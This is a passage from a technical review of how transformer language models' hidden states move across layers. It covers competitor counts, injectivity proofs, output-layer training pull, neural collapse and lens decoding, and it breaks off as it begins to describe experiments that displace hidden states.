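The first step is to measure the shared part at every layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the mean cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs, and the norm of the average state divided by the average norm of the states. The second measure is near 1 when all states point the same way. In the example with m of length 3, the two measures are 0.9 and about 0.95.

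Centring subtracts the average state at each layer before computing cosines. In the example, it removes m and returns the cosine similarity to 0. But the average depends on the sample. If three equally large categories point in perpendicular directions, centring changes the cosine between their directions from 0 to −0.5. Centring can also hide a real collapse, because if all states approach a single point, the centred vectors shrink toward zero but the angles between them may stay the same. Mu and Viswanath also removed the few directions with the most variance, which could erase the distinction between animals and vehicles if one of those directions separates them.

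Whitening rescales the centred states so that they vary equally in every direction. This keeps a few large coordinates from dominating the distances, but it also amplifies directions that contain little except noise. It fails with small samples. Thirty prompts in general position span at most 29 directions around their average, and whitening them with their own covariance places every pair at the same distance, so the distances can't show whether related prompts are closer together. Whitening each layer separately also gives every layer the same overall spread, which hides any contraction of the whole set.

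A third correction subtracts the similarity of random pairs at the same layer. These pairs have to match the prompts of interest in length and format, or the difference will partly reflect those features. The difference also shrinks as the baseline rises. In the model with categories, same-category pairs exceed other pairs by 0.5 in cosine similarity when m is 0, but by only 0.09 when m has length 3. Dividing by one minus the baseline restores 0.5 in both cases. If all prompts converged on one region, subtracting the baseline would remove that effect.

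Absolute distances need no correction for a constant shared vector, because it cancels when two states are subtracted. Reporting these distances separately for pairs within and between categories, along with the typical norm at each layer, would avoid most of these distortions.

### Neighbourhoods and phases across depth

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) provides a baseline from prompts chosen without regard to meaning. The average cosine similarity between the last hidden states of different prompts stayed roughly constant across layers, excluding the last layer, at about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia. The distances between prompts increased, which growing norms are enough to explain if the angles stay the same.

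These results are evidence against all prompts converging in the layers measured, though prompts with the same topic or output could still converge. They also show that anisotropy across prompts does not always increase with depth. Other researchers had found increasing similarity in Llama, but they compared tokens from the same prompt, and attention mixes information between those tokens. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* reports the same increase for words within a sentence in Llama models with bidirectional attention. Both findings are consistent with the clustering theorems.

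Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared texts' nearest neighbours across layers rather than the distances between texts. For up to 500 texts per task, they listed each text's nearest neighbours by cosine distance after every layer. They measured the overlap between successive lists by dividing the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one, so 1 means the neighbours are unchanged and 0 means they are all new. In six base language models, this overlap was 0.121 higher on average in the last third of the layers than in the first third. It was 0.144 higher in embedding models built on GPT-style networks, but only 0.015 higher in those built on bidirectional encoders.

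Neighbourhoods in GPT-style models become more stable with depth. This is compatible with contraction but doesn't establish it, because a state's nearest neighbours stay the same if all distances double or halve together. Growing hidden-state norms could also contribute to the stability, since an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the layers into phases. For each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they trained an affine map that translates the hidden state into a prediction of the model's final output. They then compared the directions of the map's largest corrections between adjacent layers. The similarity rises over the first 20% of the depth, stays nearly level for the next 59%, and falls over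 the last 21%. The final phase spans almost the same number of layers in shallow and deep models.

In the last phase, which Lombardo and colleagues call "Focal Convergence", the prediction for each prompt converges as one candidate token pulls ahead of the others. They did not measure distances between prompts. The updates in this phase become up to ten times as large and, in seven of the eight models, concentrate on fewer directions. Using fewer directions doesn't by itself bring states together, because points on a single line can be far apart. Lombardo and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational.

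Other measurements also show that the last layers move hidden states a lot. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) tracked next-word predictions for 100 passages and found that the final layer tends to displace the state more than the middle layers do. In GPT-2, Pandey and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.85 between adjacent layers in the middle half of the network, but only 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter.

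States that were settling into a fixed place would move less and less, so these late movements are evidence against settling. They don't rule out contraction between prompts, because two states can both move far in the last layers and still end up closer together.

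## How a hidden state approaches its final state

Comparing hidden states with the final states from which the model predicts tests the shared-region claim more directly than sorting prompts by topic. Mudarisov and colleagues made this comparison in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* and found that a hidden state resembles its own final state in early layers, and that the resemblance becomes more specific to that final state with depth. However, mechanisms without an attractor can produce much of this pattern.

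### Counting competitors

The group ran six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) on 1,024 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. They recorded the hidden state at the last position of each passage after every layer. They measured how far each state was from the final state of its own passage and from the final states of the other 1,023 passages.

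A competitor is another passage's final state that lies closer to the current state than the current state's own final state does. If 200 of the 1,023 other final states are competitors, the competitor fraction is about 0.2. A state whose direction was unrelated to its passage would have a cosine competitor fraction of 0.5 on average.

The group also computed an average margin, which is the mean distance from a hidden state to the other final states minus the distance to its own. A positive margin is a much weaker result than a low competitor count, because a hidden state can be closer to its own final state than to the others on average even when hundreds of the others are closer to it than its own.

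In all six models, the average margin was positive from the first measured layer under both absolute and cosine distance. Yet under absolute distance, five of the models still had hundreds of competitors over much of their depth, and the number fell sharply only later. Gemma-7B was down to a small number earlier. Under cosine distance, the number of competitors often fell earlier, but not always steadily, and in Qwen2.5-7B it rose again late in the network.

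The counts under absolute distance may be high because the hidden states are very short compared with the final states. The distance from such a hidden state to any final state is roughly that final state's norm. Its competitors are then the final states shorter than its own final state, on average about half of the 1,023, whatever direction the hidden state points in. This would also explain why the group found almost no change in these sets of competitors until near the end.

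Norms also affect the average margin. Suppose two passages have final states with norms of 50 and 150, and both intermediate states are still the zero vector. The first passage's intermediate state is then 100 closer to its own final state than to the other, and the second's is 100 farther from its own. Mudarisov and colleagues divide each difference by the norm of the passage's own final state before averaging. This gives 2 and −0.67, so the average is positive even though neither intermediate state contains information about its passage. The cosine margin does not have this bias, so it is better evidence for an early preference.

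### Input tokens and running sums

Part of the early preference comes from the last input token. Two passages that end in "the" start with the same embedding at that position, and the residual stream can carry this embedding to the final state. To measure the effect, Mudarisov and colleagues collected 2,000 further passages per model, 40 for each of 50 frequent last tokens. They compared each state with the final states of the 39 other passages ending in the same token, and with those of 39 passages ending in different tokens.

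After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine competitor fraction was 0.058 among passages with different last tokens and 0.364 among passages with the same last token. In Gemma-7B, they were 0.059 and 0.253. Chance is 0.5, so much of the apparent specificity at this depth disappears when the last token is the same, but some remains. The average margin stayed positive in all six models.

A second control removed the direction of the last token's embedding from each state and from its own final state. The cosine margin at the first layer again stayed positive everywhere, between 0.016 and 0.112. It is still unclear how much of that margin comes from the rest of the passage, because directions in later layers can also encode the token. Excluding other passages from the same document made little difference.

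A more basic reason why a state resembles its own final state is that the final state is the current state plus all later updates, so the two share a component unless later layers cancel it. If each of 32 layers added a random vector of length 1, at right angles to all earlier ones but otherwise independent of the current state, the cosine between the state after l layers and the final state would be √(l/32), or 0.18 after one layer. In 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so the competitor set would be empty almost from the start.

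The distance to the final state would also fall at every layer, from 5.6 after the first to 0 after the last. Meanwhile, the distance between two such trajectories would grow from 1.4 to 8. This happens without any attractor, so the fact that hidden states get closer to their own final states is not evidence that they get closer to each other. The real models have far more competitors than this random process does, which suggests that their early updates make up only a small part of the final state, or that their final states have many directions in common.

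### Why a straight path admits no new competitors

A falling number of competing final states can hide changes in which ones compete. Under cosine distance, Mudarisov and colleagues found that new competitors kept entering, most persistently in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the average number fell.

Let x be the current state, y its own final state and y_j another passage's final state, with u and u_j the unit vectors along y and y_j. Under cosine distance, y_j is a competitor exactly when

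g(x) = x·(u − u_j)

is negative. If the state moves along a straight line from x_0 to y, so that x(t) = (1 − t)x_0 + ty, then g changes linearly with t. At the end, g(y) = ‖y‖(1 − u·u_j), which is never negative. A linear function that is not negative at one point on the path, nor at the end, can't be negative in between. So a final state that has stopped competing, or never did, cannot become a competitor later.

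The same argument works for absolute distance. The ‖x‖² terms cancel in the difference ‖x − y_j‖² − ‖x − y‖², leaving a linear function of x that equals ‖y − y_j‖² at x = y.

The entries therefore rule out a straight approach to the final state at any speed, including a process in which every layer shrinks the gap by the same factor in all directions. They don't rule out an approach along a curve. Suppose all states have length 1 and lie in a plane, with the state's own final state at 0 degrees and another final state at 40 degrees. If the state moves from −30 degrees to 25 degrees and then to 0, it gets closer to its own final state with each move, as the angle between them falls from 30 to 25 to 0 degrees. Its angle to the other final state goes from 70 to 15 to 40 degrees, so that final state is a competitor when the state is at 25 degrees.

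An attractor can also produce curved paths, for example when distances shrink faster in some directions than in others, so the entries are evidence against the simplest picture of an attractor but not against attractors in general. Entries close to a tie can also result from rounding, since the models ran at reduced precision. The reported entry fraction is the number of newcomers divided by the current number of competitors, so a single newcomer in a set of two counts as 50%.

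Other measurements suggest that the path is far from straight. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) followed about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models. They found large angles between successive updates, which would all point the same way on a straight path. They consider these angles inconsistent with smooth motion, but caution that this comparison alone is not conclusive.

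In Pythia-410m, most middle layers turned the hidden state by roughly 26 degrees (0.45 radians), while the first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees. The measured turn in the last layer may include the effect of the final normalization, which rescales each coordinate by a learned weight. On average, OPT models did not show such a large turn in the last layer.

Liu and colleagues also looked for tokens whose states stop moving early, as they would if they had settled into an attractor. In Pythia-410m, only 0.4% of tokens stopped early, and the ones the group checked were the first tokens of documents. The states of the other tokens kept turning by similar amounts through the middle layers. In OPT-13B, 1.3% of tokens stopped early.

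### How a small gain in alignment empties the competitor set

A steep fall in the count looks like a state being pulled in. Mudarisov and colleagues show with a simple model that a small, gradual turn is enough. In their model, all final states have norm R and share one direction m:

y_j = R(ρm + √(1 − ρ²) v_j)

Here ρ sets the size of the shared part, a simple form of anisotropy, and v_j is a random unit vector in the D dimensions orthogonal to m. The intermediate state has the same form, with its own norm, its own share of m, and a unit vector w in place of v_j. The shared part affects every comparison equally, so it drops out. Another final state is therefore a competitor exactly when w·v_j is greater than a, the cosine between w and the vector v of the state's own final state.

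In high dimension, the cosine between w and a random direction follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√D. For D = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. The probability that one alternative competes is then approximately 1 − Φ(64a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,023 alternatives, the expected counts are:

| Alignment a | Angle between w and v | Expected competitors |
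|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 512 |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 267 |
| 0.02 | 88.9° | 103 |
| 0.03 | 88.3° | 28 |
| 0.04 | 87.7° | 5 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 0.7 |

Turning w by less than three degrees removes almost all competitors, although w is still nearly perpendicular to v. Satisfying the average margin takes even less alignment. At an alignment of 0.001, the hidden state is already closer to its own final state than to the average alternative, but about 485 competitors remain.

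Final states in trained models are not spread this evenly. If they varied in only about 100 directions, the alignment needed to bring the expected count down to one would be about 0.3 instead of 0.05. The group tested how much the layout matters by fitting several distributions to final states alone and using them to predict the competitor fractions of passages left out of the fit. An even spread over the sphere missed the cosine fractions by a typical factor that ranged from 1.4 in Llama-3-8B to about 80 in Gemma-7B. The projected normal, which allows more variation in some directions than in others, missed by a factor of at most 1.4. A count may therefore fall quickly because of where the other final states are, rather than because of a change in how the state moves.

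### What can stay the same while counts fall

The count must reach zero after the last layer, even in an untrained network, because the current state is then the final state and its distance to itself is zero. Only the way the count falls to zero is informative, and part of that fall may come from the last layers alone. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, which covers Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B among other models, traces how the large movement at the end develops during training. In Pythia 1B, the final layer moved the hidden state farther than the layer before it, by about 0.02 in cosine distance a fifth of the way through training and by 0.22 at the end. Llama-style models trained with a penalty on these jumps did better on downstream tasks, so good prediction doesn't require a late jump.

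A hidden state's competitors can also become less alike on average as their number falls. Mudarisov and colleagues give an example in the plane, with a state's own final state at 0 degrees and three others at 30, 90 and 105 degrees. A state at 60 degrees has all three as competitors. When it has moved a fifth of the way along the straight line to its own final state, the competitor at 105 degrees drops out. Because that competitor was close to the one at 90 degrees, its removal raises the mean cosine distance among competitors from 0.425 to 0.5. Mudarisov and colleagues don't report whether competitors in real models become more or less alike.

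States from different passages don't have to move closer together either. Suppose each intermediate state in the shared-direction model is a mix of its own v and a random direction at right angles to it. At any alignment a, the resulting directions are spread evenly over the sphere. The distances between passages therefore have the same distribution at every layer, even as each state becomes specific to its own final state and the expected count falls from 512 to below 1. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports roughly constant cosine similarity between prompts for Llama and Mistral models, which would be consistent with this.

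The size of the bank also limits the result. Even when the competitor set is empty among 1,023 alternatives, up to about 0.3% of all possible final states could be closer, which could still be an enormous number of texts. Within the available sample, bank size hardly affected the cosine fractions. The averages for random banks of 128 to 1,024 passages were within 0.01 of each other.

Other researchers can't yet check the numbers from the original data, because the paper's project contains the manuscript source and figures but not the analysis code, hidden states or random seeds.

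### Final states with the same next token

Mudarisov and colleagues grouped final states by their most probable next token, which tests one part of the shared-region claim. In all six models, the mean distance within groups was smaller than the mean distance between groups, under both absolute and cosine distance. The groups may still overlap, and the pressure from the shared unembedding alone could produce this arrangement.

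The group also tested whether the distance between final states reflects the probabilities of tokens other than the top one. For each passage, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, then found other passages for which each of those tokens was the top prediction. The less probable a token was for the original passage, the farther the final states of those other passages tended to be from the original's. This trend held in all six models under cosine distance, but it was significant in only four under absolute distance. The difference makes sense because the final normalization removes most of the effect of a state's length.

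The cosine distance between two final states was correlated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates the other. The correlation ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a linear fit on distance would explain about 6% of the variation in divergence in Mistral-7B and 40% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two final states can therefore be far apart and still lead to similar predictions.

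These results show where trajectories end, but not that they moved closer together on the way. Testing that would require following the same-token groups through the layers. The competitor counts don't show this either, because they include final states with the same top token. A state already in the region for its next token could still have many competitors, all from that region. Counting same-token and different-token competitors separately would distinguish reaching the region from reaching one exact point in it.

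### Distinct prompts keep distinct states

Trajectories from different prompts almost certainly never merge, however close they come. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts lead to different final states at the last position with probability one. Their theorem covers GPT-style models with smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the weights start at random values, and it still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps of ordinary size.

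In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate any two given prompts. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final state. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them together. It also holds after training, because gradient descent steps can't map a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume.

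Someone could still build a model that maps different prompts to the same hidden state, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to output distributions. If that extension holds, a model almost surely produces at least slightly different output probabilities for two different prompts, even when their top token is the same.

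None of this rules out contraction, because the theorem excludes a distance of exactly zero but sets no minimum distance. For example, under the rule "halve the number and add 3", sequences that start from 0 and 20 both approach the attractor at 6. After 20 steps they are about 0.00002 apart, but they never coincide, because different numbers always have different halves.

Measured distances say more. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two states that coincided. The smallest absolute distance between any pair grew with depth:

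| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

After one layer, the prompts with the closest states are probably those that end in the same token and whose earlier text has had little effect. Later layers separate these states by adding more of the context, and growing norms also increase the distance between them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured the distance from each state to its nearest neighbour in Llama 3 and Qwen models and took the lowest 1% as the hardest cases. These smallest distances tended to grow with depth, but they stayed roughly level after division by the average norm at each layer.

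The hardest cases therefore neither converge nor separate much in relative distance. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, the relative distance between the closest prompts at the last layer stayed near 0.2 throughout training, so training did not pull them together there.

The theorem depends on exact arithmetic, but computers round. When von Strauss rounded the stored states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per coordinate, no two coincided, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding step was proportional to the largest coordinate in a layer, so a few very large coordinates could have made it too coarse for the others. These coincidences are not evidence that the unrounded states were converging.

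Both studies identify the closest states separately at each layer. The closest pair after layer 5 may be far apart by layer 20, when a different pair is closest. Nearest-neighbour distances can therefore stay level while some pairs move together and others move apart. Identifying which pairs move together requires following the same pairs through the layers.

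## The pull of the output layer

Mudarisov and colleagues found that final states with the same top token form compact groups. Training pressure from the output layer may explain this, since such groups could arise in any well-trained classifier. The groups support the attractor reading only if they go beyond what the output layer requires.

### The gradient at the final state

Let u be the normalized final state and w_t the row of the unembedding W that belongs to token t. The logit of token t is w_t·u, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_t. If the text continues with token y, the cross-entropy loss is

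L = −log p_y = −w_y·u + log Σ_t exp(w_t·u)

The derivative of the first term with respect to u is −w_y. The derivative of the second is the average of all rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. Together they give

∂L/∂u = Σ_t p_t w_t − w_y = Wᵀ(p − e_y)

where e_y is a vector with a 1 for token y and a 0 for every other token. Gradient descent goes against this gradient, so it moves the state toward the row of the correct token and away from the average row. The pull equals 1 − p_y times the difference between w_y and the weighted average of the other rows, so it fades as the model becomes confident.

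All contexts followed by y have the term w_y in common. Suppose that training could move states directly, in very small steps. Two states with the same next token would then never move apart, because half their squared distance would change at the rate

−Σ_t (ℓ_t − ℓ'_t)(p_t − p'_t)

where ℓ and ℓ' are the logits of the two states, and p and p' their probabilities. The sum is never negative, because the loss is a convex function of u.

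In practice, training changes the weights, and each update shifts the states of all contexts at once. Training also moves the row w_y toward the states that precede token y. The skip connections carry the pull on contexts with the same next token back to earlier layers, though the layers in between modify it.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. Contexts 1 and 2 both continue with A but start at opposite points. Context 3 continues with B and starts at the same point as context 1. One descent step of size 1, applied directly to the states, has this effect:

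| Context | Next token | Start | Average row | Pull | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 1) | (−0.11, 0.45) | (1.11, −0.45) | (1.11, 0.55) |
| 2 | A | (0, −1) | (−0.11, −0.45) | (1.11, 0.45) | (1.11, −0.55) |
| 3 | B | (0, 1) | (−0.11, 0.45) | (−0.39, 0.42) | (−0.39, 1.42) |

The distance between contexts 1 and 2 falls from 2 to 1.11, and their probability of A rises from 0.26 to 0.70. Contexts 1 and 3 start together and end 1.73 apart. These changes happen over one training step, not from one layer to the next.

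If we add a third coordinate in which all three rows are 0, no logit depends on it. So if contexts 1 and 2 differ by 5 in that coordinate, they will still differ by 5 after the step. The output layer pulls states together only along directions that affect the logits.

A real context can continue in several ways. If token t follows it with probability q_t, the average pull is Wᵀ(q − p), which vanishes when the model's probabilities p match q. Two contexts that continue with A 90% and 60% of the time have the same top token, but the loss favours different final states for them.

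### Neural collapse

Taken to its extreme, this pull produces neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 for image classifiers that continue training after they have stopped making errors. It has four signs at the last layer:

- The states of each class shrink to the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart, like the three rows in the example.
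- Each class's row in the output matrix lines up with the class average.
- The classifier picks the class whose average is nearest to the state.

A language model is a classifier with one class per token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, measured how close small language models come to neural collapse. They trained 30 architectures, with 64 to 1,024 dimensions and 1 to 12 layers, for up to 10 passes through TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They grouped the last-layer states by the token that actually came next, which gave 29,233 classes.

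Their measure of spread within classes, relative to the distance between class averages, fell as models grew, more because of width than depth. It also fell with more training and with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Class averages spread more evenly over a sphere, and the nearest class average matched the model's own prediction more often. But the unembedding rows did not line up with the class averages as models grew.

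The link with prediction quality also appeared among models of the same size. Among 21 copies of one two-layer model, trained on the same data in different orders, differences in spread accounted for about 19% of the variation in validation loss, and differences in agreement with the nearest class average accounted for 49%.

The measure of spread depends on the length of the states, because it divides the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class averages. Doubling the length of every state would cut the measure to a quarter of its value without changing any angles. The class averages did grow longer with width and training, so part of the reported collapse may reflect longer vectors.

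Wu and Papyan give four reasons why next-token prediction prevents full collapse. First, the angles between all class averages can be equal only if there is at most one more class than there are dimensions, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Second, some tokens are far more frequent than others. Third, the same context can have different continuations, and its hidden state cannot equal the averages of two classes at once. For example, over half of the TinyStories sequences open with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those cases. Fourth, language models are usually trained on the same text only a few times, so training ends long before the loss could approach zero.

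These experiments support the idea that training pulls same-token states together. But Wu and Papyan left the question of how collapse develops across layers to future work, so their results don't show whether states gather gradually over depth or only at the end.

### How the pull changes with training and scale

Ambiguous contexts may hinder collapse less than expected. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) argue in *Structure Before Collapse* that long contexts almost never occur twice in the training data, so nearly every one appears with a single next token. A model with enough capacity could then collapse by memorizing the token that followed each context.

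They tested this on artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs describes a coloured shape, and the model has to name one of eight combinations, such as "red circle". Early in training, the last-layer states of a red circle and a red square were similar, although nothing in the labels connects them. After much longer training, this similarity weakened and the states grouped mainly by label, especially in larger models.

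Grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by meaning could remain visible in earlier layers, as we would expect if the output layer pulls on hidden states. Large language models train for only a few passes through their data, so they may stay closer to the early phase of training, when states still reflect what contexts have in common beyond their next token.

The pull also doesn't steadily reduce the dimensionality of the representation as a whole. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effective rank of hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. During training, the states first collapsed rapidly onto few directions and then spread across substantially more, while the loss kept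 pushing the models toward better predictions.

Model size affects how closely the distances between hidden states reflect the output layer. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu compared these distances with the directions that the unembedding uses most. In ten models, the distances in intermediate layers matched these directions better than random ones, by 9 to 24 standard deviations at the peak. In Pythia models with at most 1,024 dimensions, the match in the late layers weakened during training even as the loss improved, while models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept it.

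Xu traced the loss of this match in small models to a few dominant directions that had turned away from the ones the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the match. A distance curve for the late layers of a small model may therefore mostly reflect variation that has little to do with the prediction. The match describes which directions account for the distances, not whether the distances shrink, so a good match doesn't imply contraction.

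### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

To see when a prediction takes shape, researchers decode hidden states before they reach the output. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization N and the unembedding to the state after any layer:

logits(l) = W N(h(l))

This works poorly if earlier layers store the prediction in other directions. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) therefore first applies a learned correction:

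logits(l) = W N((I + A_l) h(l) + b_l)

Here I is the identity matrix. Training fits the matrix A_l and the vector b_l separately for each layer, so that the decoded probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final output. Setting both to zero gives the logit lens.

Lombardo and colleagues counted how often each lens ranked the model's final top token first, and the two lenses gave very different timings. Over roughly the first fifth of the depth, the learned map's success rate rose from about 20% to 35%, while the logit lens reached about 1%. In the long middle phase, the learned map rose to about 56% and the logit lens stayed between 3% and 10%. The logit lens climbed to between 30% and 50% only in the last fifth.

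Much of the information about the next token is therefore available long before the unembedding can use it directly. Part of the early success probably comes from the last input token alone, since some words have highly predictable successors. More importantly, states can contain the same decodable information without being close together. A learned map can pick out a component of length 1 from states of norm 100 that are far apart in every other direction.

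A prediction that can be decoded at one layer can also still change in later layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such findings. False examples in a prompt derail the prediction only after a critical layer. Multilingual models pass through states that resemble English before they produce a word in the target language. Two prompts that call for the same word in different languages could therefore have similar hidden states in the middle layers that later move apart, which would be the opposite of contraction.

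The timing is consistent with the output layer causing states to group late in the network. If states with the same next token drew together mainly in the last fifth of the network, where the logit lens begins to work, the fact that the unembedding must map them to the same token would be enough to explain it. Earlier grouping would be harder to explain this way, but still possible, because training also shapes the earlier layers to produce the right output.

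### Convergence in directions that barely affect the prediction

The output layer exerts no direct pull along directions that leave the logits unchanged, so contraction along them would need another cause. Real unembedding matrices have few or no such directions, so a natural choice is to study the directions that change the logits least. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W ranks perpendicular directions by how much a step of a given size along each changes the logits, with every token weighted equally.

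*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examines the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembeddings of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. For each text, Xu replaced the final state's component in these directions with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. However, it changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model.

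A prediction depends mostly on a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" may be likely, and a small change in the gap between their logits can change which one the model predicts. Xu found that the difference between the output matrix rows for the two leading candidates has several times its expected share in the weakest directions. When only two tokens are plausible, training also pulls the hidden state along this difference. The output layer could therefore cause the contraction along the weakest directions.

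A better test would rank directions by their measured effect on the prediction. Xu computed such a ranking from a separate set of texts. In all ten models, removing the lowest-ranked 10% or 20% of directions raised the loss less than removing random ones. But Xu did not measure whether the states of different contexts converge along the low-ranked directions. The ranking also applies only to the final state, because at earlier layers a direction that the unembedding ignores may still affect the layers that follow.

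### Convergence before the prediction is decodable

A second way to separate the explanations is to check whether the hidden states of contexts with the same eventual next token move closer together while a tuned lens still gives the wrong token for them. The comparison group would be contexts with other next tokens, at the same layer, for which the lens also fails. Both groups need this restriction because the lens already gives the right token for a sizeable minority of contexts after the first layer, which leaves hardly any layers before it starts to succeed.

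No study discussed so far has combined a lens with distances between prompts. A positive result would show that the contraction starts before a linear map can read the answer, which a simple account of late writing does not predict. It would still not rule out training pressure.

### Contexts with the same output distribution

Contexts that share a top token usually differ in the probabilities of other tokens, and the output layer should preserve those differences. Comparing contexts with the same full output distribution avoids this problem. Their logits must agree up to an additive constant, but their hidden states can still differ in ways that don't affect the distribution. If those differences also shrank with depth, the output layer could not be the direct cause.

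*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on small transformers. One artificial language repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so the next-token distribution after a first bit of 0 is the same as after a first bit of 1. The model must still distinguish these two contexts to predict the third bit.

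The group fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states to the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden states. The map recovered these probabilities well when it used all layers together. Distances between the recovered points closely matched the ideal distances (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore preserved distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token.

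The linear fit failed when it used only the final layer. It succeeded in the final layer for another artificial language, where different ideal states also imply different next-token probabilities. Both results are consistent with the readout explanation, because no later position uses the final state and the last layer can discard whatever the next prediction doesn't need. But they are limited evidence for a late merger, because the fit also failed in every other single layer of the first model, and a poor linear fit doesn't mean that the states moved closer together. The artificial languages also had only two or three tokens.

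None of the work described here has followed pairs of inputs with matched output distributions through the layers of a large language model. Mudarisov and colleagues matched passages by their last input token, which does not control for the output distribution.

### Correcting deviations or writing the answer

Defenders of the attractor reading can reply that a learned pull is still a mechanism. The gradient explains why layers would learn to bring same-token states together, but not how they do it, and once training has set the weights, they do it during every run.

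The remaining question is whether later layers correct deviations or merely write the answer. A correcting layer moves each state h part of the way toward a common target c, giving h + α(c − h), with α between 0 and 1. A writing layer adds the same vector v to each state, giving h + v.

A writing layer leaves the absolute distance between two states unchanged, although adding a long v to both can reduce their cosine and relative distances. A correcting layer with α = 0.5 halves the absolute distance. Either layer could produce compact groups in a plot of cosine distance, but only the correcting layer contracts the states in the ordinary sense.

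The late updates that Lombardo and colleagues measured look more like writing than correction, because they are large and mostly concentrated in a few directions. They are also nearly perpendicular to the current state, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. A correction can also be nearly perpendicular to the state if the deviation it removes is only a small part of it.

Real layers can mix both operations, and which token they write depends on the state. A small displacement might leave that token unchanged, so that the layers add the same vector and the gap persists. A larger one might change the token and send the state toward another token's region. Distinguishing the two operations therefore requires experiments that displace a hidden state and measure whether the gap shrinks.

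## Experiments that displace a hidden state

Most of the measurements so far follow hidden states that a model produced on its own, so they can't show what its layers would do to other states nearby. An attractor has to draw in every state in its basin, including states that no prompt leads to. If the trajectories of a thousand prompts all pass through one narrow region, the layers may push stray states back into it, or no trajectory may ever have strayed. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases, which is why the return claim requires one.

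Let h be the undisturbed hidden state and e the gap between it and the displaced one. After the next layer, the gap is

e(l+1) = e(l) + [f_l(h + e) − f_l(h)]

A layer that adds the same update to the original and displaced hidden states leaves the distance between them unchanged. The distance can shrink only if the two updates differ in a way that offsets the gap, so absolute distance gives the clearest test of contraction.

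### Moving states onto a grid

Fernando and Guitchounts ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B with a single prompt, the film line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They recorded the undisturbed trajectory of the last token as a control. They then replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer with points from a grid, typically 10 by 10, and followed each trajectory over the next 12 sublayers (six layers).

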